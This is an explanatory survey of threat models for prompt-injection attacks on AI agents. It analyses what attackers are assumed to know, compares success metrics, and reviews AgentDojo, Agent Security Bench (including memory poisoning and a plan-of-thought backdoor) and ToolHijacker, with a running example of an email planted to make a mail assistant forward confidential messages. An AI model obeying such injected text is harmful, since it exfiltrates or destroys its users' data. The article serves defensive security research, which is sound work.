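# Threat models for attacks on AI agents: what the attacker is assumed to know

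## What an attacker can know about an agent

An AI agent is a large language model that carries out a user's task by calling tools, such as a web search or a mail client, and reading their results over several steps. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, count a system as agentic if it takes input from its surroundings, plans over several steps, calls tools or runs code, and updates its memory or state after acting. Much of what an agent reads, such as web pages, shared documents and incoming mail, comes from strangers. An attacker can plant instructions in that material, and researchers have regularly published such attacks since 2023, commonly with their success rates.

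Each such figure applies to a particular attacker. An attacker who knows which language model the agent runs on, what its tools do and how the user worded the request can write a different attack from one who has only an email address to send it to. Security researchers state these assumptions in a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, can do and knows. Papers on agents differ widely in what they assume the attacker knows, and sometimes use the same word for different assumptions.

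### One task, from request to reply

Suppose an assistant manages the mailbox of an employee at a small firm. It can search, open and send messages. The employee asks it to find out when the printing company's invoice is due.

The assistant's language model only produces text. The framework is the software around the model, and it contains the prompt templates, the tool definitions, the memory and the code that decides which model or tool runs next. Before the employee types anything, the framework starts the conversation with a system prompt, in which the developer describes the assistant's role, and a set of tool schemas, which are machine-readable descriptions of each tool's name, purpose and arguments. The employee's request follows. The model then produces a tool call, a structured piece of text that names the search tool and supplies a search term. The framework recognises the call,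 runs the search on the mail server and appends the result to the conversation. The model uses this longer conversation to produce a call to open one of the messages. The framework appends the full text of the message in the same way, and the model answers with the due date. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes this cycle of reasoning, action and observation as the typical design of an agent.

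Outside content enters with the tool result. The developer wrote the system prompt and the employee wrote the request, but anyone who has the address could have written the message that the assistant opens. Hofer and colleagues explain that the framework joins all of this text into one sequence, in which only special markers separate the developer's words from the employee's and a stranger's. The model's architecture does not enforce that separation.

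### Attacks by someone other than the user

In an indirect prompt injection, someone other than the agent's user or operator places instructions or false data in content that the agent reads while working. In the mailbox case, the attacker sends an email instructing the assistant to forward a confidential message to an outside address. When the employee asks about the invoice some days later, the search returns the attacker's email along with the real one. The model may then act on the planted text with the employee's permissions, so the attacker never has to log in to anything.

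A user can also attack the system directly. In jailbreaking, the user gets a model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. In direct prompt injection, the user's input overrides the system prompt. Either way, the attacker can read the reply and try again at once. *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these malicious users from external attackers, who take no part in the exchange between user and agent and work through web content, data sources or tool responses. An external attacker can reach users who have done nothing wrong, but sees far less than a malicious user does.

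Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues argued that an application that retrieves outside text blurs the line between data and instructions, so a stranger can steer someone else's system remotely. They also observed that prompt injection takes less technical skill than older attacks on machine learning and almost no knowledge of the model. The injected text may arrive in a web page retrieved by a search, an email to an assistant that reads and sends mail, or a snippet that users paste in without noticing what it contains. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4, on code-completion tools and on their own test applications. These qualitative examples showed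 that the attack was possible but did not measure how often it would succeed.

### Goal, capabilities and knowledge

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing machine-learning defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) describe a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They insist on writing it down because otherwise either no experiment can refute the claims made for a defence, or any experiment can. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) had already used the same three parts in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, similarly arranges its taxonomy of attacks by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge.

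The attacker's goal must be specific enough for an observer to check whether it was met. In the mailbox case, the goal could be to have a copy of a given message sent to an address the attacker controls. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, counts an attack as successful if the model reveals a protected string, emits a specified token, or selects a forbidden action.

Capabilities are what the attacker can do to the system. The mailbox attacker can send mail but cannot edit the system prompt, alter other people's messages or operate the send tool directly. Benchmarks differ in the capabilities they assume. In *AgentSecBench*, the attacker can write or influence both retrieved content and tool outputs. In *On Task, Off Track* (2026), another benchmark, the attacker can only add text at a designated place and cannot delete, replace or reorder what is already there. In the mailbox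 example, an attacker who controlled the search tool's whole output could hide the genuine invoice, which an attacker could not do just by sending one more email.

An attacker's knowledge is separate from their capabilities. For example, an attacker may know the full text of the system prompt without being able to change it.

### Five items of knowledge

Biggio and colleagues listed five things an attacker might know about a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories): the training data, how the system turns real objects into numbers, the type of learning algorithm, the trained model itself, and feedback in the form of labels for inputs the attacker has chosen. Most of these concern the inside of one model. An agent has more parts, so a different list of five suits it: the model, the framework and its tools, the task and the data in the environment, the defences, and feedback.

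The vendor sometimes advertises which model the assistant runs on. If the firm built the assistant itself, an outsider has to guess. If the model has open weights, an attacker who knows its name can download them and compute gradients, which indicate how small changes to a text would shift the probability of the output the attacker wants. If the model is proprietary, the attacker can usually buy access to the same service and practise on it, but gets back text rather than gradients. The practice copy may also differ from the deployed one in version or settings.

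The framework is easier to learn about if the vendor sells the assistant to anyone who asks. The attacker can open an account, watch the tools at work, question the assistant, and read the documentation, or the source code if it is open. *Just Ask* (2026) studies an attacker who knows only that a language model sits behind a chat interface and who tries to recover its system prompt through conversation. It judges success by whether repeated and varied attempts yield consistent answers. Consistency makes a recovered prompt plausible but doesn't prove that it matches the original. This method requires being able to talk to the assistant, so a stranger with only an email address can't use it on an in-house assistant that answers to one employee.

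The employee's request is the hardest item for an outsider to learn, because it does not yet exist when the attacker sends the email and later appears on a screen he cannot see. He can only guess it from common habits, such as asking mail assistants to summarise unread messages or find a date. How much he knows about the data in the mailbox depends on who he is. Any attacker knows the emails he sent and may find colleagues' names on the firm's website. A supplier or former employee may also know the subject lines of whole threads, which a complete stranger would not.

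A vendor may describe some of its defences publicly, and an attacker with an account will notice a dialogue that asks for confirmation before the agent sends mail. But the attacker cannot see a filter that silently removes suspicious messages, and so cannot tell whether the filter blocked an email or the model read and ignored it.

Feedback is whatever the attacker sees after a trial and can use to improve the next one. If the goal is to have a message forwarded, its arrival proves that the attack worked. If nothing arrives, the assistant may never have opened the email, a filter may have caught it, the model may have disregarded it, or the model may have tried to comply and got the address wrong. If the goal is to delete a file, the attacker gets no signal without some other view of the mailbox. Outside the laboratory, each failure may also alert somebody.

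An experiment can give the attacker feedback that the threat model does not list as an assumption. Li and colleagues attacked commercial web agents without knowing their internal workings. For one attack, which targeted stored credit card details, they note that the attacker cannot observe the agent because the product is closed. But they ran the agents themselves, compared several versions of their planted posts, and found that the simplest worked best. To make the same comparison, a real attacker would need an account to test on or victims whose agents reported back.

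### White-box, grey-box and black-box

Researchers usually summarize all this with one of three terms. White-box means the attacker has full knowledge of the target, grey-box means partial knowledge, and black-box means knowledge of only its inputs and outputs. In machine learning, the terms became common in work on classifiers, especially image classifiers.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked an image classifier that MetaMind hosted online. Their attacker did not know the architecture or the training data and could only submit images and read the labels that came back. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) traces this arrangement to cryptography, where a system that answers any chosen query is called an oracle. The attacker used the labels to train a substitute model with known parameters,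 designed images to mislead it, and sent them to MetaMind's classifier, which mislabelled 84.24% of them. The same method produced error rates of 96.19% and 88.94% on models hosted by Amazon and Google.

Biggio and colleagues had also tested an intermediate attacker with "limited knowledge", who knows the type of classifier and how it represents its inputs but doesn't have the trained model. This attacker gathers similar data to build a stand-in. A later paper, *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2019), sets out a version of the scheme in symbols. The white-box attacker knows the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters, written as (*D*, *X*, *f*, *w*). The grey-box attacker has an imperfect version of each.

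A single label such as "black-box" could describe what an attacker knew about a classifier, because a classifier is one component with one input and one output. In Papernot and colleagues' experiment, the attacker chose the whole input and saw the whole output, but could not see inside the classifier. In the mailbox example, the attacker contributes one email to a long conversation that others wrote and may never see a reply, so he has less than black-box access in the original sense. Yet he may know the framework completely, because its code is open, while knowing nothing of the employee's request. If each of the five items takes only three values (full, partial, none), there are 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 possible attackers, too many for three labels to distinguish.

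Current papers apply terms such as "black-box" to different things. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots directed by a language model, applies them to the whole system. Its black-box attacker, also called "no-box", has no prior internal knowledge and can only speak or type to the robot as a user would. Hofer and colleagues apply the terms to the language model alone. Their black-box attacker receives only text from the model, but knows the prompt templates, the conventions for calling tools and every tool schema. The robotics survey would class this attacker as grey-box. A reader who assumed that both papers meant the same thing by "black-box" would be comparing an outsider with someone who knows details of the system's design.

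The definitions also differ in what other information they give the attacker. *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models* (Smith, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2023) lets a black-box attacker obtain or estimate the probabilities a model assigns to a text. Papernot and colleagues had withheld these probabilities from their black-box attacker, arguing that real attackers more often see labels. *On Task, Off Track* describes its setting as black-box and gives the user's request to the program that writes the attacks. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) withholds the system prompt and the defences but provides the user's request and a report on every attempt. The paper calls this threat model "deliberately permissive" and states that it does not estimate real-world risk.

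| Work | Target | What the "black-box" attacker lacks | What the attacker still has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | Image classifiers | Architecture, parameters, training data | Labels for chosen inputs |
| Smith and colleagues | Language models | Architecture, weights, gradients | Outputs, including probabilities |
| Huang and colleagues | Robots directed by a language model | Any prior internal knowledge of the system | Voice or text input as a user |
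| Hofer and colleagues | Tool-calling agents | Weights, architecture, gradients | Text from the model, prompt templates, all tool schemas |
| *On Task, Off Track* | Language models and agents | Parameters, gradients, internal activations | User's request, tool descriptions, relevant initial data, criteria for success |
| Damianakis and Psounis | Tool-calling agents | Weights, gradients, system prompt, defences | User's request, transcript and success signal after each attempt |

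*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that 28 of 37 works assume a black-box attacker and nine a white-box one. It classifies attackers by whether they have access to the model's parameters, so the 28 include attackers who see text or scores as well as attackers who see only whether they succeeded. The count does not show how many of them were also given the tool schemas or the user's task.

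Hofer and colleagues justify assuming a well-informed attacker by citing Kerckhoffs's principle. Under this principle, which dates from 1883, a designer should assume the attacker knows how the system works, apart from small secrets such as encryption keys. Carlini and colleagues require that the owner can easily replace any such secret and that nobody can extract it by querying the system.

By those two requirements, the tool schemas in the mailbox case are poor secrets, because every customer's copy of a commercial assistant probably shares them and an account holder may be able to extract them. The employee's request is a better secret, because it changes with every task and a person who can only send mail cannot query for it. The principle therefore gives good reason to assume that the attacker knows the agent's design, including its defences, as Carlini and colleagues urge. It gives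 much weaker reason to assume that the attacker knows the exact task, which Hofer and colleagues treat as a separate dimension from access to the model.

### Two ways of counting success

The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attacker achieves their goal. Success@N is the share of test cases in which at least one of N separate attempts succeeds. A test case here pairs a user's request with an attacker's goal, for example, the invoice question with the goal of forwarding a confidential message.

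Suppose a researcher makes four attempts at each of ten test cases, for forty trials in all. If an attack succeeds four times on the same case, its attack success rate is 4/40, or 10%, and its Success@4 is 1/10, also 10%. If another attack succeeds once on each of four cases, its attack success rate is still 10%, but its Success@4 is 4/10, or 40%. When every attempt is a single trial, Success@N is at least the attack success rate and at most N times that rate.

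Hofer and colleagues report a gap of this kind for OpenAI's GPT-5. Their best automated attack had an attack success rate of 4.7% and a Success@4 of 30.0%. Another had a nearly identical success rate of 4.5% but succeeded at least once on only about 14% of the cases. The best attack's figures cannot come from four single trials per case, because a 4.7% success rate would then allow a Success@4 of at most 18.8%. The researchers prepared each attack four times from different random starts and ran every resulting injection six times, so each attack had 24 chances to succeed on each case. A reader cannot convert one measure to the other without knowing how many runs make up an "attempt".

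Success@N describes an attacker who can make N attempts. In the mailbox case, the attacker must be able to send N emails without anyone reporting them or a filter learning from them, and needs some sign that one has worked to know when to stop. Damianakis and Psounis use "attack success rate" for a measure closer to Success@N, the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeds within a given number of attempts. Their attempts are not independent, because the program that writes the injections can use the transcript to revise one that failed. Hofer and colleagues use the same name for a per-trial rate, so the two papers' rates measure different quantities even where the model and task are the same.

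## AgentDojo: what a right or wrong guess about the target is worth

AgentDojo is a benchmark in which an agent does office work in simulated applications, and some of the data it reads contains an attacker's text. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also used the benchmark to measure how much an attacker gains from knowing the names of the user and the model, and how much the attacker loses by guessing them wrong. Attack papers usually assume these effects rather than measure them.

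### Four simulated workplaces

The benchmark has four environments. Workspace contains email, a calendar and a cloud drive, while Slack contains team messages and web pages. The other two simulate a travel agency and a bank. Each environment has its own tools, invented data, user tasks (for example, paying a bill described in a file) and injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals (for example, emailing a security code to an outside address). The test cases pair every user task with every injection task in the same environment.

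| Environment | User tasks | Attacker's goals, 2024 | Cases, 2024 | Attacker's goals, version 1.2.1 | Cases, version 1.2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 | 14 | 560 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | 35 | 949 |

The last two columns show why later papers, including that of Hofer and colleagues, count over 900 combinations where the original paper has 629. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), wrote new Workspace goals that involve stealing data in bulk. According to the catalogue entry for the institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect* (2025), the benchmark's maintainers later merged these goals into the main version. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a version of the benchmark for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software,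 lists 14 Workspace goals. (It also lists 20 Slack user tasks instead of 21, which would make the total 944.) The added goals raise Workspace's share of the combinations from 38% to 59%, so averages over the old and new sets cover different mixtures of tasks.

A program decides whether an attack succeeded by inspecting the state of the environment after the run, for example whether the bank's records show a transfer to the attacker's account. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too. An attack that achieves only part of its goal counts as a failure. One travel goal requires the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model used for most of the detailed experiments, often did one of the two, but the attack's success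 rate for that goal was 0%.

### What the standard attack knows

The benchmark's standard attack, called "Important message", is a fixed template written as a message from the user. It addresses the model by name and asks it to carry out the attacker's goal before the original task. To fill in the template, the attacker needs the user's name, the model's name and his own goal. He does not need the model's weights, the tool schemas, the wording of the user's request or any knowledge of defences. The text does not change in response to failures. Debenedetti and colleagues' software also includes a separate attack for an attacker who knows the tools.

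The template contains nothing about the user's request, but the benchmark uses the request to decide where the template goes. Each user task comes with a list of the tool calls needed to solve it. The attack code looks up those tools, finds the marked places in their outputs where an outsider could plausibly have written, and puts the injection in all of them. An agent that solves the task in the expected way will therefore read it. In the mailbox example, this is like assuming that the employee will ask a question that makes the assistant open the attacker's email. A real attacker would have to multiply the measured success rate by the chance that someone asks such a question, which AgentDojo does not estimate.

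The fixed places also determine how much of the agent's input the attacker controls. GPT-4o carried out the attacker's goal in 92% of the Slack cases, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that this is because the attacker controls a large part of what the tools return there. Injections near the end of a tool's output succeeded most often, with average success of up to 70%. Some injections replace information that the user's task requires. In an example from *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the injection has overwritten the bill's contents, so the agent cannot complete the task even if it ignores the attacker.

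### The price of a wrong name

Debenedetti and colleagues tested how much the names of the user and the model contribute to the attack by running it on GPT-4o with neutral wording ("the user", "the model"), with correct names and with incorrect ones. The results differ between versions of the paper. The figure for both correct names in the current version matches the 47.7% that the main results give for the standard attack on GPT-4o, but the figure in an earlier version does not.

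| What the injected text names | Success rate, current version | Success rate, earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45.8% | 45.8% |
| Correct user | 46.1% | 49.8% |
| Correct model | 44.8% | 44.4% |
| Both, correctly | 47.7% | 53.1% |
| Wrong user | 23.2% | 23.2% |
| Wrong model | 23.7% | 25.1% |

The developers' release notes, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of agentdojo*, record a fix to the travel tasks that required a new benchmark version. That fix may explain the change. In both versions of the table, a wrong name roughly halves the success rate, while a correct one raises it only a little.

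An attacker who isn't certain of the user's name has to weigh the two outcomes. Let *p* be the probability that his guess is right. On the current figures, naming the user gives an expected success rate of 46.1*p* + 23.2(1 − *p*), while leaving the name out gives 45.8. Naming the user is better only if

*p* > (45.8 − 23.2) / (46.1 − 23.2) = 22.6 / 22.9 ≈ 98.7%.

It takes about 75 correct guesses to make up for one wrong guess. With the earlier figures, the threshold is 22.6/26.6, or 85%. Naming only the model doesn't help in either version, because the attack does slightly worse with the correct model name than with neither name.

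Naming both correctly adds 1.9 points in the current version. The experiment did not include a text with one correct name and one wrong one. If such a text did as badly as one with only a wrong user name, the attacker would need to be about 92% sure that both names were right (22.6/24.5) for naming both to help on average.

These thresholds look more precise than they are. With 629 cases, a success rate near 46% has a 95% margin of error of about 3.9 points, and the difference between two such rates, treated as independent, has a margin of about 5.5. The gain of 0.3 points from the correct user name corresponds to two cases out of 629. The true gain could be nearly six points, which would lower the threshold to about 80%, or it could be negative, in which case naming the user would never pay. The 1.9-point gain from both names also lies within the margin, although the 7.3-point gain in the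 earlier version does not. The losses of about 22 points, some 140 cases each, are far too large to put down to sampling error. (The same tasks recur in many cases, and every wording was tested on the same cases, so a proper analysis would need the individual results.)

The system prompt may partly explain why attacks succeed less often when they use the wrong user name. AgentDojo's default prompt gives the user's name as Emma Johnson, so a message signed by somebody else contradicts it. The experiment does not test this explanation. If it is right, a wrong name should lower the success rate less when the developer has left the user's name out of the prompt.

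For the attacker in the mailbox example, the employee's name is usually easier to get than the model's, because many firms build email addresses from it. The cautious choice is to name neither, which lowers the success rate by at most a couple of percentage points on the current figures. The standard attack's success rate on GPT-4o therefore depends very little on the assumption that the attacker knows both names. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude more broadly that current attacks gain only a little from side information about the system or victim. This experiment supports that conclusion for the two names, but it did not vary what the attacker knows about the tools, the user's request or the defences.

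### Choosing the best of four texts

Debenedetti and colleagues also compared the standard attack with three simpler templates: one that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions, one taken from an earlier benchmark called InjecAgent, and one that presents the goal as an item on a to-do list. On GPT-4o these succeeded in 5.4%, 5.7% and 3.7% of cases. A fifth attack, called "Max", takes the most effective of the four texts for each test case. It counts as successful if any of them succeeds, and it reached 57.6%, about ten points above the standard attack alone. (The paper's appendix prints 57.7% for the standard attack, which must be a misprint for 47.7%, because the best of four texts cannot do worse than one of the four.)

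An attacker can choose the best of the four texts for a case only if he knows how all of them perform on it. He would need a copy of the agent with the same model, data and user request, and he would need to see which attempts worked. This is far more task knowledge and feedback than the standard attack requires, even though the four texts are public and crude. Debenedetti and colleagues describe Max as a model of an adaptive attacker. It adapts to the test case, but none of its texts is designed against a particular defence.

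A less informed attacker with four attempts could get the same result by trying all four texts on the live system. Max is then a form of Success@4 in which each attempt uses a different text, and some of its advantage may come from having more attempts. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, repeated attacks on five injection tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Debenedetti and colleagues did not run the standard attack four times per case, so their figures don't show how much of Max's advantage comes from choosing the best text rather than from extra attempts.

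Later work uses the same counting rule. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which tests a defence, tries seven templates on each of 130 pairs and counts a pair as broken if at least one template works.

### How far the 2024 figures still apply

The name experiment used a model from May 2024, and the standard attack is much less effective against some newer models. Inspect Evals lists a success rate of 7.3% against Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. A wrong name could lower that rate by at most 7.3 points, so the break-even calculation for GPT-4o can't be assumed to hold for this model. Researchers still use the attack. *SecPO* (October 2026), a paper on training models to resist injections, uses it as its static test.

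Even for GPT-4o, the figures depend on the software. When Inspect Evals ran the same version of the model in June 2025, the standard attack succeeded in 31.4% of cases, compared with 47.7% in the original experiment. Without an attack, the model completed almost the same share of user tasks as before. The rerun used a later version of the tasks and different code to operate the agent. The 16-point difference is several times larger than the attacker's largest gain from correct names in the original experiment.

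*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) repeated the name experiment, again on GPT-4o, in the banking environment with goals that involved emailing the user's personal data to the attacker. The attack succeeded in 12.7% of cases with neither name, 15.8% with the correct user, 14.3% with the correct model and 16.8% with both. A wrong name of either kind reduced the success rate only to 11.1%. On these figures, naming the user raises the expected success rate if the attacker is more than about 34% sure of the name, while naming the model does so above about 50%.

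That advice is nearly the opposite of what the 2024 figures imply, but there is little evidence for it. The main experiment in the same paper combined 16 user tasks with four versions of the attacker's goal. If the name experiment used the same 64 combinations, each case accounts for 1.6 points, and the best and worst wordings differ by only about four cases. A wrong name that halved the success rate, as in 2024, would also have changed only about four cases. The repeat therefore gives a reason to doubt that a wrong name always reduces the success rate that much, but it doesn't show that the reduction is small. Max gained only 2.5 points over the standard attack in the repeat, compared with ten in the original.

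No one appears to have published a repeat of the name experiment on a model released in 2025 or 2026. In the nearest recent work, *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models on AgentDojo and placed the same injection either in a tool's output or in the tool's description. Google's Gemini 3 Flash followed the injection in 8.8% of cases when it was in the output and 74.6% when it was in the description. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the figures were 54.9% and 6.8%. In 35 of the 78 pairs of models, the model that followed the injection more often in one place followed it less often in the other. An attacker who can write in both places would therefore gain a good deal from knowing which model he faces, because he could choose the place where the injection is more likely to work. The 2024 experiment could not have shown this, because its attacker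 used the model's name only to address it.

An attacker can also gain far more from practising on the target model than from knowing its name. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute had a team develop new attacks against the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using some of the Workspace user tasks and keeping the rest for testing. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of the test cases, and the strongest new one in 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, though the team had not designed them for those. CAISI infers that real attackers may succeed without detailed information about the target environment. However, the team could experiment on the target model and see the results, and the comparison does not show how much of the 70-point gain came from that access and how much from the team's skill.

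## Attacks through tools and multi-agent frameworks

The standard AgentDojo attacker writes only into the data that tools return. Sakib and colleagues found that some models follow the same injected text far more often when it is in a tool's description. The tool's supplier writes that description, which a stranger sending an email can't edit, and the framework shows it to the model before the user has asked for anything.

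An attacker can also reach an agent by writing its prompts, getting false records into its memory, or exploiting the messages that agents pass to each other. All these attacks depend on the software around the model, so two attackers who know equally little about the model may differ greatly in what they know about that software and which parts of it they can change.

### Agent Security Bench

*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests attacks on ten simulated agents, including a system administrator, an e-commerce manager and an academic search assistant. The agents have 50 tasks and 20 ordinary tools between them. The benchmark adds 400 attack tools and 400 attack tasks, such as permanently deleting a customer database. An attack succeeds if the agent uses the attacker's tools.

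The threat model covers five parts of the agent.

| Part of the agent | What the attacker knows | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Nothing about its architecture, training data or parameters | Nothing |
| Tools | Every detail of his own attack tools | He can add them to the agent's toolkit |
| System prompt | The text he supplies | He can insert text |
| User's request | The request itself | He can alter it, for example by adding a trigger phrase |
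| Retrieval database | Black-box access only | He can cause the agent to store false records |

The retrieval database holds records of earlier tasks and the plans the agent made for them. Before a new task, the agent looks up similar records and uses them as examples. The attacker can't inspect the database or the program that measures similarity, but if he gets the agent to carry out his task once, the agent saves a record of it.

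Zhang and colleagues justify each kind of access separately. Platforms such as RapidAPI let third parties offer tools, so an attacker could offer one too. People who find it hard to write a good system prompt hire freelancers or use prompt-writing services, and some of these freelancers or services may be malicious. Someone who has compromised the chat software could intercept and alter the user's request. These attackers are all plausible, but each has a different kind of access, and offering a tool on RapidAPI does not let an attacker edit the user's request.

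Every attack in the benchmark adds the attacker's tool to the toolkit, but the attacks differ in what else the attacker changes. In the plan-of-thought backdoor, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, the attacker puts worked examples into the system prompt. In these examples, a request containing a certain trigger leads to a plan with an extra step that uses the attacker's tool. The attacker then puts the trigger into the user's request. The averages below cover 13 language models.

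| Attack | What the attacker changes besides the toolkit | Average success rate | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | User's request | 72.7% | 25.2% to 98.4% |
| Indirect injection | A tool's response | 27.6% | 4.8% to 62.5% |
| Memory poisoning | Records in the database | 7.9% | 1.9% to 25.7% |
| Plan-of-thought backdoor | System prompt and user's request | 42.1% | 4.8% to 100% |
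| Mixed | User's request, a tool's response and database records | 84.3% | 40.8% to 100% |

Direct and indirect injection use the same five templates. The main difference is whether the attacker adds the text to the user's request or to a tool's response, so the 45-point gap between their averages roughly measures the advantage of being able to edit the request. Twelve of the 13 models followed the direct version more often. The exception was GPT-4o, which refused 20% of the tasks under direct injection and 6.5% under indirect injection. Part of the gap may arise because an agent reads a tool's response only if it calls the tool, and several of the models could barely complete the tasks. Without any attack, the average agent completed 29% of its tasks, and the one running on Mixtral 8x7B completed none.

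The weak models' results also show how much an attacker gains by knowing its own tool. The agent on GPT-3.5 Turbo completed 8% of its users' tasks but used the attacker's tool in 98.4% of the direct injections. To complete a user's task, the agent has to work out which tools it needs and use them all. The injected text names the tool to use, which probably makes the attacker's task much easier, and any attacker who supplied the tool can name it.

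Zhang and colleagues apply "black-box" to the database. Their attacker has no inside knowledge of the model either, but the term would be a poor description of him as a whole. Papernot and colleagues' black-box attacker could only query a classifier, whereas this one can rewrite the agent's instructions. His backdoor succeeded every time against GPT-4o, although he knew nothing about the model. "Grey-box" would be closer, but it also refers only to knowledge. This attacker's strength comes mostly from his capabilities, which none of the three terms describes.

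Zhang and colleagues ran the indirect injection only with the attack tool added, so we can't tell how much of its 27.6% depends on access to the toolkit. The figure does not apply to the stranger in the mailbox example, who has not installed a tool and must get the assistant to misuse its ordinary ones.

### ToolHijacker and its stand-in system

An agent with thousands of tools can't show the model all their schemas at once, so many designs choose a tool in two steps. A retriever, a program that scores how closely texts match, compares the user's request with every tool description and returns the few best matches. The language model then picks one of those. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents ToolHijacker, an attack in which the attacker publishes a tool whose description gets it through both steps. The attacker chooses a type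 of task in advance, such as questions about the weather, and wants the agent to pick the published tool however the user words the request.

Shi and colleagues call the setting "no-box". The attacker cannot read the tool library, see which tools the retriever returns or how many, inspect the retriever or the model, or query either one. He has much less access than the "no-box" attacker in Huang and colleagues' survey, who can talk to the robot. He knows the type of task he is targeting but not the users' wording, and he can read the documentation templates and interface specifications that the tool platform gives developers.

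The attacker prepares the attack on a stand-in system, which Shi and colleagues call a shadow framework. He has a language model write some requests that users might plausibly make, collects descriptions of competing tools, and chooses a retriever and a model that he can run or rent. One half of his tool's description resembles the requests, so that the retriever ranks it highly. A program revises the other half until the stand-in model picks his tool over the competitors. One version of the attack needs only the stand-in model's text output, while the other uses gradients and so requires open-weight models. Unlike Papernot and colleagues' substitute model, the stand-in uses nothing from the target, and the attacker's description first reaches the real system when he publishes it.

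Shi and colleagues tested the attack on two tool libraries, MetaTool (199 tools) and ToolBench (9,650 tools). For each library, they chose ten types of task and collected 100 wordings of each. The text-only version, prepared on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, made GPT-4o choose the malicious tool in 96.7% of the MetaTool trials and 88.2% of the ToolBench trials. Across the eight target models, its success rate ranged from 77.7% to 99.6%.

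No experiment in the paper gives an attacker full access to the target, so it is unknown how much lacking that access weakens the attack overall. Shi and colleagues did vary the parts of the stand-in one at a time. The experiments below all use a single MetaTool task, so they are better evidence of which gaps in the attacker's knowledge matter than of how much each one matters.

| What the attacker does not know | When his guess is right or good | When it is wrong or poor |
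|---|---|---|
| Model (text-only version) | 98.3% on average, with the same model in stand-in and target | 96.6% on average, with different models |
| Retriever (gradient version) | 100%, with the same retriever | 95%, on a closed retriever from OpenAI |
| Number of tools retrieved (text-only version) | 99%, with five in both systems | 89%, when the target retrieves only one |
| Users' wording (gradient version) | 98%, after preparing on seven guessed requests | 32%, after preparing on one |

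Most of these losses are small. The text-only version is also less affected by poor guesses about users' wording, and it succeeded at least 92% of the time even when the attacker had prepared it using a single request. The attacker doesn't need to learn what users will type if a language model can write a handful of good guesses.

Guessing too few competing tools hurts the attack more than guessing too many. When the stand-in retrieved only two tools, raising the number that the target retrieved from one to five cut the success rate by 16 points for the text-only version and 50 points for the gradient version. Stand-ins that retrieved five or more tools gave better and steadier results. An attacker who doesn't know how many tools the target retrieves should therefore practise with more competing tools than he expects.

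The averages for the model also hide some large drops in success. A gradient attack prepared on Llama 2 7B succeeded against Llama 3 70B only 34% of the time. *ToolFlood* (2026), a paper on attacks that keep valid tools out of the model's sight, cites ToolHijacker's results as evidence that such attacks, which their authors call black-box, still depend on the model. Shi and colleagues stress how well the attack carries over between models. Both readings fit the data, because the attack typically loses little success on a different model but can lose a great deal.

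### What the no-box attacker does know

The attacker relies throughout on knowing that the target retrieves tools first and then selects one, though the list of what he cannot access doesn't mention this. Shi and colleagues measured what each half of the tool's description contributes. Without the half written for the retriever, the text-only version's tool reached the model for 65% of requests and the model chose it for 63%. Without the half written for the model, the tool reached the model every time, but the model chose it for only 5%. An attacker who didn't know about the retriever would have no reason to write for it. Five hand-written injections, none designed to get past a retriever, succeeded in 1% to 28% of the MetaTool trials on GPT-4o.

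The attacker may also have the target's prompt template. Shi and colleagues mark the stand-in's components with a prime: its model *E*′, its retriever *f*′ and its tool documents *D*′. In the formula for the gradient version, the instructions before and after the list of tools have no prime and use the same symbols as the target's. If the two systems did share a template, the stand-in resembled the target more closely than the threat model suggests. No experiment in the paper varies the template, so its value to the attacker is unknown.

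ToolHijacker's success rates also apply only once the malicious tool is in the agent's library. An attack counted as a success if the model named the attacker's tool. Shi and colleagues argue that agents run whatever tool they select without further checks, but they measured only the selection.

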